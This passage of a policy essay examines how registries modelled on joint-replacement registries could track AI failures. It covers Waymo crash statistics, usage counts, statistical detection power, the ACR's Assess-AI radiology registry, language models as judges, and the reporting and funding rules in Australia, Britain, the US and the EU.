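| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| An air bag going off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Waymo calculates the human benchmark from police crash records and traffic volumes in the cities where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Some streets are more dangerous than others, so Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also adjusts the human injury rate upward, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

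This last correction is reasonable but affects the result. If Waymo applied it by dividing the police figure by 0.68, the uncorrected human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower instead of 82%. The figure for serious injuries has no such correction but is based on very few cases. The published percentages imply about three Waymo crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo also has to obtain police reports to confirm these injuries and marks a case as unknown until it does, so the count could rise.

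The results for individual cities are less certain than the total. In San Francisco, IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 35% lower than that of human drivers, while Waymo's own figures put injury crashes there 90% lower. The two figures cover different years and different kinds of crash. The results also depend heavily on the human benchmark, which is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's injury rates in the two cities are similar, at 0.67 and 0.56. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that the weaker IIHS result may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable.

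Streetsblog USA also considers human drivers a low standard, as its headline shows. The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. It is still the right comparison for a city deciding whether driverless taxis would make its streets safer, but it can't show whether Waymo is safer than other driverless cars. Comparing them, as a joint registry compares implants, would require the other companies' mileage.

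Crash rates also leave out some harms, such as when a driverless car blocks an ambulance without hitting it. In July 2026 the Department of Transportation urged developers to stop driverless vehicles from getting in the way of police, fire engines and ambulances, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. Miles are also an imperfect basis for comparison with human drivers. Waymo counts every mile without a human driver, presumably including those its taxis drive empty between customers. Nobody inside could be hurt on those miles, whereas a human driver's car always has at least one person in it.

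Finally, the 271.3 million miles combine years of driving under successive versions of the software. If a recent update had made the cars worse, the total would hide it, just as the NexGen brand average hid the failing knees.

### What developers publish about use

The developer of an online assistant processes every query and knows which version answered it, so it can count exposure more exactly than any joint registry can. Outsiders see little of this. OpenAI has announced how many people use ChatGPT each week, but that figure is a rough count of users, not of queries or conversations, and it does not separate one version from another.

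Anthropic has published research on how people use its assistant, Claude. Its system, Clio, groups similar conversations in a batch into clusters, and Claude then labels each cluster. This can show what share of the batch concerned medical questions, for example. To work out how many medical conversations there were overall, an outsider would also need the total number of conversations from which the batch was drawn.

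*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry, and listed the effects of AI models after release among the subjects where information is lacking. Researchers have tried to fill the gap using public sources. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis of the online forum r/ChatGPT, which found that posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, companionship or emotional support grew substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. Without usage data, the researchers could not tell how common such use was, because people who post about an assistant may differ from those who only use it.

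A registry could get its denominator from a daily count of uses for each version, divided by broad purpose, without seeing what anyone had typed. The count would miss some use, because people can run models released for download on their own computers, and the developer has no way of knowing how often they do.

### How much use it takes to detect a failure

Even with a perfect count of uses, a version has to stay in use long enough for failures to accumulate. Suppose a tool for drafting clinic letters makes a serious error once in every 100,000 uses, and an update doubles that rate. An analyst can check for the increase with the same Poisson calculation and limit of 0.05 as the Australian registry's screen.

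At the old rate, 900,000 uses would produce nine errors on average. Fifteen or more would occur by chance only about 4% of the time, so the analyst sets the alarm at 15. If the rate has doubled, the average rises to 18, and the probability of at least 15 errors is 79%. To have about an 80% chance of detecting a doubling (80% power), the analyst therefore needs enough uses to expect about nine errors at the old rate.

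If clinics use the tool 10,000 times a day, that takes 90 days. Many versions will not last so long. GPT-4o's major updates came about ten weeks apart. The table shows how the chance of detection depends on how long a version runs:

| Time in use | Uses | Errors expected at the old rate | Errors needed for an alarm | Chance of detecting a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 140,000 | 1.4 | 5 | 15% |
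| 10 weeks | 700,000 | 7 | 13 | 64% |
| 90 days | 900,000 | 9 | 15 | 79% |

These figures understate the data needed because they assume that the analyst knows the old rate exactly. If the analyst has to estimate the old rate from an equally long record of the previous version, they need about twice as much data, or 1.8 million uses of each version. Smaller changes are much harder to detect: a 20% increase takes about 165 expected errors, and the clinic tool would take four and a half years to reach that number.

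A popular chatbot accumulates exposure far faster than any joint registry ever has. With 100 million uses a day, it would reach 900,000 uses in 13 minutes. With that much data, an analyst could study rare failures, compare versions that ran for a single day, or examine small groups of users separately.

But the calculation counts only the failures that somebody recognises and records, and Price writes that errors by medical AI often go unnoticed. If people notice one error in 100, the recorded rate falls from one in 100,000 uses to one in ten million, and detecting a doubling takes 90 million uses. The chatbot would still reach that number in about 22 hours, but the clinic tool would need nearly 25 years. Heavy use does not help to detect errors that nobody ever notices, and it does not speed up the detection of slow harms, such as dependence on an assistant.

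## What would count as a failure of an AI system

Even with a perfect count of uses, calculating a failure rate requires deciding which uses count as failures. Joint registries count revisions, in which a surgeon removes or alters an implant. Revision is an incomplete measure of failure, but it is practical to count because it is a discrete, serious event that hospitals already record and that involves one identifiable device.

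### Five candidates

Few failures of AI systems have all four properties:

| Failure | Discrete | Recorded anyway | Serious | Tied to one system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed diagnosis | Usually | Only if someone discovers it later | Often | Partly, because a doctor also looked |
| Crash of a driverless car | Yes | Mostly | Varies | Usually |
| Wrongly refused loan | The refusal is, but the error is not | The refusal is, but the error is not | Often | Yes, if the program decides alone |
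| Faulty code | Often | Often, once someone fixes it | Varies widely | Only if the record names the AI |
| Harmful advice from a chatbot | Sometimes | The conversation is, but the harm is not | Varies widely | Weakly |

Among AI failures, a car crash is the most similar to revision surgery, which is one reason driverless cars have the most reliable failure rates. By contrast, if a program and a doctor both miss a bleed in the brain, the hospital records the scan as normal. It learns of the error only if someone finds the bleed later and goes back to the old images.

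A bank learns which of its borrowers fail to repay, but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It could estimate how many would have by lending to a random sample of them. If it lent to 50 and 40 repaid, it would not follow that 80% of the refusals were wrong, because a bank that loses its money on one loan in five would usually make a loss. Whether a refusal was wrong depends on the applicant's risk of not repaying, which can't be determined from one applicant's outcome.

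Programmers keep a dated history of changes to their code, which shows when someone removed a faulty piece. But the history may not show which AI system wrote the code, or how much a programmer changed it before adding it. A chatbot's developer has a record of the conversation but doesn't know what the user did next. If someone follows a chatbot's bad advice about a medicine and falls ill, the hospital will probably record the illness without mentioning the chatbot.

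The closest general equivalent to a revision may be a reversal, when a person undoes what the system did. For example, a programmer removes code the system wrote, a bank grants on appeal a loan the system refused, or a doctor overrules an alarm. Reversals have dates and usually leave a record. Like revisions, they depend on someone's decision, but a much less serious one than the decision to operate on a patient. Many people with good grounds for an appeal never make one. A programmer may also remove sound code because the project has changed, so a registry would need to record the reason for each reversal.

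### How Assess-AI works

Radiologists have come closest to building a registry of AI failures. They write a report on every scan, which they can compare with the AI's result. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, found that making this comparison by hand was fairly common, although ten participants were not yet monitoring their AI.

The American College of Radiology (ACR), the main professional body for American radiologists, launched a registry called Assess-AI in late 2024 to make the comparison automatically. ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs* and an article by three people involved in ACR's AI programs, Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten (2026), in *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI*, describe the process. For a program that looks for bleeding inside the skull, it works like this:

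1. The program marks a head scan as positive or negative, and a radiologist writes a report on the same scan.
2. Software on the hospital's own system collects the AI result, the text of the report, the patient's demographic details and technical information about the scan. The hospital removes identifying details. The only one the registry requires is the date of the scan.
3. The registry puts the results of different AI products into a common format. A language model reads the report and answers a set question, such as whether the radiologist found bleeding inside the skull.
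4. The registry compares the two answers. The case is concordant if they agree and discordant if they don't.
5. The hospital sees its concordance rate on a dashboard, and can break it down by scanner or software version.
6. For a discordant case, staff at the hospital can identify the patient again and examine the images, the report and the AI result together.

ACR calls the language model's answer "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has checked it. ACR acknowledges that such models can invent findings or be overconfident.

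By May 2026 the registry covered twelve uses (ACR, 2026). Ten concern findings that are either present or absent: bleeding inside the skull, blood clots in the lungs, collapsed lungs, blocked arteries in the brain, broken necks, loose air in the abdomen, misplaced tubes, fluid around the lungs, pressure that displaces the brain, and blocked fluid around the brain. The other two, bone age and breast density, are matters of degree, so someone has to decide how large a difference counts as disagreement.

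ACR also announced a technical paper in its own journal on the registry's design, infrastructure and functions. The announcement gives no results for any product. Early on, Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported that four health systems were fully live and dozens more were joining. Participation could grow, because thousands of imaging facilities already send data to ACR's other registries. A new ACR accreditation program may also encourage monitoring. According to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026), it will assess whether facilities continuously monitor their AI, starting with ten pilot sites in early 2027.

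### Comparing hospitals or comparing products

A joint registry compares designs, whereas Assess-AI mainly compares hospitals. Each hospital can see how its results differ from the national figures and from those of facilities of a similar type, region and setting. At the launch, ACR's *American College of Radiology Launches Landmark Artificial Intelligence Quality Registry* described the national comparison as one with sites that have "identical or similar products", but in 2026 ACR described it as one with sites that use AI for the same purpose.

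Suppose one product agrees with radiologists on 90% of scans at every hospital, while its rivals agree on 96%. A hospital using that product will look normal if it compares itself only with other users of the product, but it will notice the gap if it compares itself with every hospital that uses AI to look for bleeds. The narrower comparison is better for finding local faults, such as a scanner upgrade that makes the program less accurate at one site, so a registry needs both. To work as joint registries do, it would also have to compare the products and tell buyers the result. ACR describes reports for hospitals and developers, not a public list of poor performers.

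Hospitals also differ in how common a condition is among their patients. Coombs and colleagues warn that a program's alarms will be correct less often where the condition is rarer. Suppose a program catches 90% of bleeds and correctly clears 95% of other scans. At a hospital where 10% of patients have a bleed, two-thirds of its alarms are correct. At a hospital where 2% do, only 27% are, although the program is equally good at both.

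### What agreement does not show

A disagreement between program and radiologist has three of the four properties of revision. It is discrete, it comes from records that hospitals already keep, and it concerns one product. But it may not be serious, and the radiologist may be the one who is wrong.

Agreement is a bigger problem, because both may be wrong. This becomes more likely if the radiologist sees the program's answer first. Imagine 1,000 scans, 50 of which show a bleed. The program misses 10 of the bleeds and raises 20 false alarms. A radiologist working alone would miss only two bleeds, both of which the program also misses. In the second column, the radiologist sees the program's answer and gives way in half of the cases where they would have disagreed:

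| | Radiologist works alone | Radiologist sees the AI result first |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the program | 30 | 30 |
| Errors in the radiologist's reports | 2 | 16 |
| Discordant cases | 28 | 14 |
| Concordance | 97.2% | 98.6% |

The program is the same in both columns, and the reports are much worse in the second, yet the concordance rate is higher. Reviewing the 14 discordant cases would not expose the problem, because the radiologist was right in all of them and all 16 errors in the reports are in cases where the radiologist and the program agreed.

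High concordance is also easy to achieve when a condition is rare. A program that labeled every scan normal would agree with 95.2% of the reports in the first column, so a registry should show concordance separately for scans with and without the finding.

There is some evidence that agreement between people and a program can change when the program does not. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* tested two programs on chest X-rays from two British hospital trusts. Over three months, agreement stayed stable at one trust and rose at the other, while the programs' results were largely stable. The rise could reflect growing reliance on AI. But the researchers ran the programs on past X-rays to simulate real use, so it could also reflect a change in the patients or in how doctors wrote their reports.

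A sudden fall in concordance is still a useful warning that something has changed, but steady or rising concordance is much less informative. A hospital could get better evidence by having radiologists record an opinion on a random sample of scans before they see the AI result. This would take extra time, and for urgent scans it might delay the alarm that the program is meant to give.

### Language models as judges

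The concordance rate also depends on how well a language model reads the reports. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested this using a commercial program that looks for bleeding inside the skull. The program had flagged 1,469 (4.9%) of 29,766 head scans from 14 hospitals. The radiologists could see its results when they dictated their reports. Nine language models then read the conclusion of each report and judged whether it described a bleed.

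Two radiologists checked 1,726 of these conclusions. They examined every case in which the program and the language models' joint verdict disagreed, and a small sample of the others. In 236 cases (14%) the wording was too ambiguous or incomplete for them to decide. On the remaining 1,490, one of the two best models, Llama 3.3, correctly identified 85% of the reports that described a bleed, but also wrongly flagged 28% of those that did not. The smallest model did no better than chance. Models often misclassified swelling on the scalp as bleeding inside the skull.

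These error rates are higher than they would be across all the reports, because the radiologists mostly checked disagreements. Flanders and colleagues cite a study of 332,809 head scans in which a language model missed one bleed in a check of 200 unambiguous reports. That result may be too favourable, because the AI program had flagged all 200 scans.

Even a low rate of misreading can distort the results when the condition is rare. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 reports describe a bleed, and the language model reads all of those correctly but misreads 1% of the other 9,500 as describing one. It will count 595 bleeds. A program that made no errors would then appear to have missed 95 of them, or 16%.

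The program's score also depended on which language models judged it. Flanders and colleagues used a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The program scored 0.57 when all nine models voted and 0.52 when GPT-4o judged alone, a statistically significant difference. A registry that replaced its language model could therefore report a change in a product that had not changed, so it should record the versions of both the judge and the product.

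Flanders and colleagues conclude that a vote among several models is more reliable than a single model. That is plausible, because the models' random errors partly cancel out. But the program's higher score is not evidence for this conclusion, because judges that made the same mistakes as the program would also give it a high score.

### Monitoring with few checked cases

The alternative is for experts to establish the correct answer, which is called a label in machine learning, but labels are expensive. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that hospitals should monitor AI with formal statistical tests that need as few labels as possible. It cites a review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release.

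They propose two main kinds of test. The first checks whether the data have changed, for example because patients are older or a scanner produces different images. If only the inputs are compared, this needs no labels. The second checks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerable amount. If *M*₀ is the program's performance before release, *M*₁ its performance now and *τ* the largest acceptable fall, the test raises an alarm when the data give strong evidence that

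*M*₀ − *M*₁ > *τ*.

Suppose a hospital will accept a fall of three percentage points in accuracy. Experts check 400 cases from before release and 400 recent ones, and find that accuracy has fallen from 92% to 84%. If the true fall were only three points, a measured fall of eight or more would occur by chance about 1.4% of the time, so the hospital has good reason to act. With only 100 cases from each period, that probability would be about 14%, which is too high to justify an alarm at the usual 5% limit.

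If performance has not fallen by more than the tolerated amount, the test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time. The hospital can also calculate in advance how likely the test is to detect a fall of a given size. For a true fall of eight points, the chance is about 70% with 400 cases from each period but only 29% with 100. The absence of an alarm in a small sample is therefore weak evidence that performance is still acceptable.

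The 5% applies to each test. A hospital that tested its data for changes every month would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing changed. Dolin and colleagues point to statistical methods that limit false alarms over many tests.

The guarantees also rest on several assumptions:

- The cases within each period are independent and come from the same population. Repeated scans of one patient, or a new scanner halfway through, would break this assumption.
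- Someone has chosen a tolerable fall that makes clinical sense.
- The labels are correct. If they come from reports by radiologists who deferred to the program, the test will control its error rate precisely while measuring the wrong thing.

If a hospital had experts check cases only after the first test found a change in the inputs, it would need fewer labels but would miss changes in how the inputs relate to patients' outcomes. For example, a new treatment might make the same lab results less dangerous, so that a program's risk scores become too high even though the inputs haven't changed.

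Experts can also focus on the most informative cases, such as those where the program is least certain. The error rate in those cases alone would make the program look worse than it is, but Dolin and colleagues cite methods for focusing on them without invalidating the test. Experts should also check some cases at random, because checking only uncertain ones would miss the errors the program makes with confidence.

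But random checks are an inefficient way to find rare errors. When the radiologist in the earlier example worked alone, the program and the radiologist both called the same 932 scans normal, and both were wrong about two of them. An expert who rechecked 100 of these scans at random would have only about a 20% chance of finding at least one of the two errors.

Dolin and colleagues limit their proposal to programs that make predictions and leave out systems that generate text. They also recommend tracking what happens to patients, but treat that as a separate task.

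### Linkage and privacy

Following patients could reveal errors that nobody noticed at the time. If a man whose scan was called normal returns to hospital three days later with a large bleed, someone can look at the first scan again. Assess-AI cannot link the bleed to the earlier scan from the data it requires, because those data do not identify the patient. Joint registries keep identifiers such as the NHS number, which allow them to link a patient's later records to earlier ones.

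The hospital that took the scan still has the patient's name, and its software can trace discordant cases back to patients. The hospital could search its own records for patients who returned and send the registry only the result. FAMOS used a similar arrangement, analysing the X-rays inside each trust. This protects privacy, but the hospital will not know if a patient went to a different hospital the second time. Joint registries would miss many revisions if they relied on the first hospital to report them.

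One solution is for every hospital to convert patient numbers into codes using the same secret method. The registry could then match the codes without seeing the numbers. An unusual combination of age, date and diagnosis could still identify a person.

Ong and colleagues report that over the next few years the European Union also plans to link its records of device registrations, clinical investigations and surveillance. That will make it easier to track a product, but not to find out what happened to a particular patient.

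Linkage is harder for chatbots because it would mean joining people's private conversations to their medical records, which most users would probably refuse. Researchers could recruit volunteers instead, but volunteers may differ from other users, and detecting rare harms would require a very large group.

### Registries by sector or by model

A joint registry deals with one kind of operation in one kind of institution. A general-purpose language model may summarise medical notes in a hospital, assess loan applications in a bank and mark essays in a school. These institutions keep different records under different privacy rules, and they mean different things by failure. A registry could cover one sector or follow one model everywhere:

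| | Registry for one sector | Registry for one model |
|---|---|---|
| What it includes | All AI products used for a task, such as finding bleeds | All uses of the model, whatever the task |
| Common outcome | Possible | Unlikely |
| Natural comparison | Rival products | Earlier versions |
| Linkage to what happened later | Possible through patient or customer numbers | Difficult, because each sector has its own identifiers |
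| What it could miss | A fault spread thinly across sectors | A rival that does the same task better |

The sector registry is closer to the model that has worked for joint replacements. It can define an outcome that everyone in the field understands and compare products that do the same job. Radiology has the beginnings of one. The Coalition for Health AI, an American industry group, is taking a product-based approach within healthcare. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI embarks on post-deployment monitoring for AI as FDA oversight lags*, health systems will share their results on agreed measures through the coalition's registry of model cards (standard descriptions of AI products).

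Pooling counts across sectors could still expose some faults sooner, as pooling across countries does for implants. Suppose an update makes a model confuse dates more often, and hospitals, banks and schools each record four such errors where two would be normal. No sector would have much reason to investigate on its own, but together they have 12 errors where six would be expected, and a total that high would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

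This works only if all three record the type of error as well as the harm. A confused date might lead to a wrong dose in a hospital and a wrong mark in a school, and adding those harms together would make little sense. The best arrangement is probably a separate registry for each sector, all recording the underlying model and version in the same way. The registries could then exchange counts of uses and errors for each version without sharing anyone's medical, financial or school records.

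### Harms that no single record shows

All these registries would miss some harms if they only counted bad events one at a time. If a program misses 15% of bleeds in a group that makes up one in twenty patients with bleeds, and 5% in everyone else, its overall miss rate is only 5.5%. Price notes that the usual reporting of medical AI problems doesn't cover worse performance for particular groups, and that a health system that notices it has no obvious way to tell others.

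Assess-AI can help detect whether a system fails more often in some groups of patients, because hospitals send it patients' demographic details, and Coombs and colleagues recommend comparing results by age and sex. But if the AI and radiologists both miss more bleeds in one group, concordance may look equally good for every group.

Other harms arise because many organisations use the same system. If five banks each refused 10% of applicants independently, only one applicant in 100,000 would be refused by all five. If they all used the same model in the same way, it would be one in ten. Real banks fall somewhere in between, since they look at similar credit histories. Each bank's refusal rate is 10% in either case, and each refusal may look reasonable, so only someone who could follow applicants from bank to bank would see that some people could not borrow from any of them.

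## Who reports, who pays and who can withdraw a system

An organisation that follows applicants from bank to bank, or patients from hospital to hospital, needs records from those institutions, money to analyse them, and someone who will act on a warning. Australia and Britain both have joint replacement registries that receive nearly every record, though the two countries organised and paid for them differently. The United States also has a registry, but it has grown much more slowly.

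### Why hospitals report

The Australian Orthopaedic Association, the surgeons' professional body, runs Australia's registry under a federal grant. Reporting is voluntary, but Okafor and colleagues report that 100% of surgeons and hospitals participate.

Britain's National Joint Registry is closer to a state service. It describes its board as an expert committee of NHS England, which runs the public health service in England. A software company collects the data and the University of Bristol analyses them, each under its own contract. Private hospitals have had to report since 2003 and NHS hospitals since 2011.

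*Implementing large-scale data quality validation in a national arthroplasty registry* (Boulton, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) compared the registry with the health service's hospital statistics. The registry held 68% of NHS operations in 2004, 87% in 2006 and 99% in 2010, which confirms that most of the rise came before reporting became compulsory. Porter and colleagues put the 2004 figure at only 43%, perhaps because they used a different count of operations. The hospital statistics are an imperfect basis for comparison, since in 2013 the registry held 17% more operations than they did.

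From the start, the registry could estimate roughly how many operations it was missing by comparing its records with implant sales, because manufacturers paid it a fee for every implant they sold until 2014. NHS purchasers and hospitals also agreed targets for complete records, which hospitals had to meet to earn top-up payments. Hospitals began paying for the registry themselves in 2014. They could not save money by leaving operations out, because the registry based their charges on the number of operations they submitted or the number in the hospital statistics, whichever was higher, as the National Joint Registry's *Highlights* explains.

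By 2012 coverage had stopped improving at about 95%, so the registry began auditing hospitals' own systems. The first audit, for the year to March 2015, found more than 7,000 missing operations. Hospitals had failed to report 9.7% of hip revisions but only 5.6% of first hip replacements. Such a gap makes implants look better than they are. A registry of AI systems would probably have a wider gap, because software can count uses automatically but a person usually has to notice a failure.

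Legal protection may also encourage reporting. The Australian government has declared the registry a protected quality assurance activity, according to AOANJRR. Courts cannot subpoena information from such an activity that identifies a person, and anyone who discloses it without permission can go to prison for up to two years, according to the Australian Department of Health's *How the Commonwealth Qualified Privilege Scheme works*. In return, the organisation must regularly publish findings that identify nobody. The protection covers only people, so the registry can still name a failing implant. A similar law for AI could protect a radiologist who reports a missed bleed, but it would defeat its purpose if it also hid the name of the program.

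The American Joint Replacement Registry also belongs to surgeons, through the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. But hospitals choose whether to join, and they pay to take part. The registry collected fewer than three million records in its first ten years, although American surgeons replace more than a million hips and knees a year. Americans have no national patient number, so the registry may never record a revision done at a hospital that hasn't joined. Claims to Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, fill part of this gap, but Medicare doesn't cover many younger patients.

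Three countries are too few to prove which feature matters most, but Australia reached full participation without making it compulsory, and the American experience suggests that ownership by the profession is not enough to achieve this. The British record points to two practical measures: an independent count that reveals operations missing from the registry, and payments that give hospitals no reason to stay out.

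### Who pays for a registry

The Australian government paid for its registry from 1998. In 2009 it decided to recover the cost through a levy on industry, under the Parliament of Australia's *Private Health Insurance (National Joint Replacement Register Levy) Act 2009* (2009). The levy applies to companies that supply joint implants on the official list that sets what private insurers must pay for each device. The government collects the money, so companies cannot punish the registry for naming their products. The Senate Community Affairs Legislation Committee's *Health Insurance (National Joint Replacement Register Levy) Bill 2009* (2009) quotes the official explanation that there would be "no possibility of funding being withdrawn" by the companies.

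Companies told the committee that the health system should pay for the registry, because surgeons, hospitals, insurers and patients all benefit. The health department replied that companies gain most directly, since the registry provides part of their post-market surveillance and helps them design new products. The companies were right that many others benefit, and general taxation would also have kept the registry independent of the companies. But the registry would then have had to compete with hospitals and schools for money each year.

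Some companies warned that a levy could make rarely used products unprofitable, including parts that surgeons need for revisions. The law therefore lets the government set the levy at zero for particular products. A small Australian manufacturer, Global Orthopaedic Technology, objected that it would pay about as much as multinationals that sold ten times as many joints.

That objection is still valid. The levy now takes account of how often surgeons use each device and what insurers pay for it, but it is capped at AU$5,000 a year per device. The Australian Department of Health's *Cost Recovery Implementation Statement* (2026) acknowledges that small and mid-sized companies are in effect subsidising larger ones. Of the 40 companies that pay the levy, 22 have devices at the cap. The government proposes to remove the cap, though probably not before November 2027.

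The levy will raise AU$3.57 million in 2025–26. The Australian court settlement over the ASR hip was AU$250 million plus interest and costs, about 75 times the registry's yearly grant. In return for the grant, the registry must maintain its screen for failing implants and pass the results to suppliers, the TGA and the committee that advises on the insurers' list. The registry cannot withdraw a product, but it reports to people who can stop its sale or question whether insurers should pay for it.

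Some levy payments had come from companies that were on the list but were not legally the sponsors of the implants. The Parliament of Australia's *Private Health Insurance (National Joint Replacement Register Levy) Amendment Act 2025* (2025) validated those payments and let the rules specify who must pay. Deciding who owes an AI levy would be harder, because one company may train the model, another may build a medical tool on it and a third may host it. The law would have to say which of them pays.

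Britain now charges hospitals £13.79 before tax for each operation, which raises roughly £3.4 million a year from about 250,000 operations. A charge per use could suit AI because it would also produce a count of uses, as the old British levy produced a count of implants sold. Companies would have a reason to understate the count, so someone would need to audit it.

### Present duties to monitor AI

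The European Union's AI Act applies its main monitoring duties to high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess borrowers, and those in many medical devices. The provider, usually the company that sells the system, must collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. It must also report serious incidents to a national authority, normally within 15 days, or within ten if someone has died. A bank or hospital that uses the system must monitor it and tell the provider about serious incidents.

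The Act originally applied these duties to uses such as hiring and lending from August 2026. In 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

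High-risk systems must also keep automatic logs, which providers and users have to store for at least six months. These logs would often be enough to calculate the number of uses, but the Act does not require anyone to send that number to an authority.

American device rules have the same gap. Manufacturers, importers and institutions such as hospitals must report certain harmful events to the FDA, but doctors and patients need not. Hospitals do not have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody. Price cites studies showing that manufacturers file almost 97% of reports, and that nearly a third arrive late, mostly by more than six months. If an AI system changes every few months, the version at fault may be replaced before the FDA receives a report.

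On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It asked which measures to use, how to detect drift, how to balance human and automatic monitoring, and how to use patients' outcomes and users' comments. The request imposed no obligations, and in 2026 Price still described the agency as working on standards. In December 2025 another federal health office proposed to roll back some of the rules that require companies selling AI within electronic health records to disclose how they trained it and how well it performs.

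The FDA can also order a manufacturer to study a device already on the market, under section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Such an order could require the manufacturer to count how often the device is used. But the FDA says that this power is limited and that the agency lacks the resources to use it much more widely, according to *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025).

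Britain tightened its device rules after an official review found serious weaknesses in surveillance. Scandals, including one over faulty breast implants, had led to the review, and Ong and colleagues say the review prompted the recent changes in the law. Since 16 June 2025, manufacturers have had to follow a surveillance plan for each device, including AI software that counts as a device, and report serious incidents to the MHRA. For all but the lowest-risk devices, they must also prepare periodic safety reports that include sales and an estimate of how many people use the device. European device law has a similar requirement.

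| Rules | Who must report incidents | To whom | Must anyone report exposure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Providers, with information from users | National authorities | No |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Developers | The AI Office | No |
| American device rules | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals | The FDA; hospitals also report to manufacturers | Not routinely |
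| British device rules | Manufacturers | The MHRA | Partly: estimates in periodic safety reports |

The British rules come closest to requiring a denominator, but sales are a poor measure of how much people use software. A hospital with one licence might run a program on ten patients a year or on ten thousand. The British registry could check its coverage against sales because each implant sold is usually used once.

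### Sharing good results as well as bad

Price proposes that systems built to collect data on failures should also collect data on good results. Other hospitals could learn from a program that works unusually well for one group of patients, or from a hospital that finds a better way to fit a program into nurses' work, but no present safety system would collect this information.

The best argument for this is that it would cost little extra. Once a hospital's software can send the FDA the results for patients whom a program serves badly, it can send everyone else's through the same connection. Price aims to improve care, but a full set of results would also supply the denominator for a failure rate. Advice on organising nurses' work is harder to share because somebody has to write it down.

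Hospitals currently have little reason to take part, because they gain nothing by sharing results and insurers rarely pay for monitoring. Price suggests that the agency running Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public insurance programmes, could pay hospitals for using AI on condition that they share how it performs. Britain's top-up payments for complete joint replacement records are an encouraging precedent, though other measures were also raising registry coverage at the time.

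Companies might object that they will spend less on improving their products if rivals can copy what they learn. Price doubts that this would happen much, because hospitals want their tools to work anyway and fitting a tool into a hospital is relatively cheap. One estimate put the cost of testing a kidney program and adding it to a hospital's routine at $90,000, compared with more than $215,000 to develop it. But $90,000 is a lot for a small hospital, which might reasonably wait for others to do the work.

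Trade secrecy also creates a legal difficulty, because an American company can argue that a duty to disclose its secrets takes its property without compensation. Price would avoid this by attaching the duty to future approvals and payments. A company seeking approval to sell a device, or a hospital seeking payment, would accept the duty in advance.

Epic, the largest seller of electronic medical record software, already pools patient records, with names removed, from many health systems and uses them to predict how similar patients will fare. Only customers who contribute their own data can use the service. This gives them a strong incentive to take part, but Epic gets most of the benefit, and it also sells AI programs that others may want to check.

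### Linking regulators' databases

Ong and colleagues want regulators to build better databases and then connect them. Companies often sell the same AI device in several countries, so each regulator may see only a few of its failures. Ong and colleagues compare using the current databases to driving in severe fog, where a driver can avoid a truck but not smaller obstacles.

Their plan has three stages:

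1. Each country builds a database that follows a device from approval through its updates and later failures.
2. Regulators connect the databases so that one can query another's without copying all its data.
3. Software searches the connected databases for signs of trouble almost as they appear, and regulators use the results to update their requirements.

The plan handles trade secrecy sensibly. Every device would have a minimum public record, with a note wherever the regulator had withheld something. A company could keep secret how its program works while publishing how well it performs. Some companies will also want to hide poor performance, but a hospital choosing a product has a much stronger claim to that information than to the program's code.

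Privacy is easier to protect under this plan because patients' records need not leave the country. Cost is a harder problem because, as Ong and colleagues acknowledge, regulators have limited time and money, and some have suffered major cuts. Professional bodies and companies have started filling the gap with their own lists of AI products. One company, Hardian Health, where two of the article's authors work, is testing a paid-for-style search platform across four regulators' databases.

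The World Health Organization's search platform for clinical trials, which covers 17 national and regional databases, is a partial precedent for AI device records. Making those databases compatible required agreed standards. However, an AI device's record would need frequent updates, while a trial's entry rarely changes.

Linking the databases would not be enough to calculate failure rates, so the first stage would also have to count uses. Information from abroad does not guarantee action either, as sales of the ASR continued after Australia's warning.

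### Monitoring only the riskiest devices

Coleman and Pencina, writing for the Paragon Health Institute, an American policy group, would monitor fewer devices. They would require extra surveillance only for devices that could seriously harm patients and are unpredictable, meaning they can give different outputs for identical inputs, such as the same breast scan. Existing safety rules would cover the rest.

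Their argument is about cost. If hospitals had to monitor every AI device closely, wealthy ones could hire specialists, while small ones might have to give up useful tools. Monitoring harmless programs would also leave less money for monitoring dangerous ones.

They propose two methods. Manufacturers of devices that change as they absorb new data would periodically repeat the tests used for the original FDA review, less often if the results stayed stable. For devices whose outputs vary by design, hospitals would use their electronic records to collect errors, safety events and signs of declining performance. Hospitals using the same device would compare results in a shared registry, which would receive only anonymous summaries.

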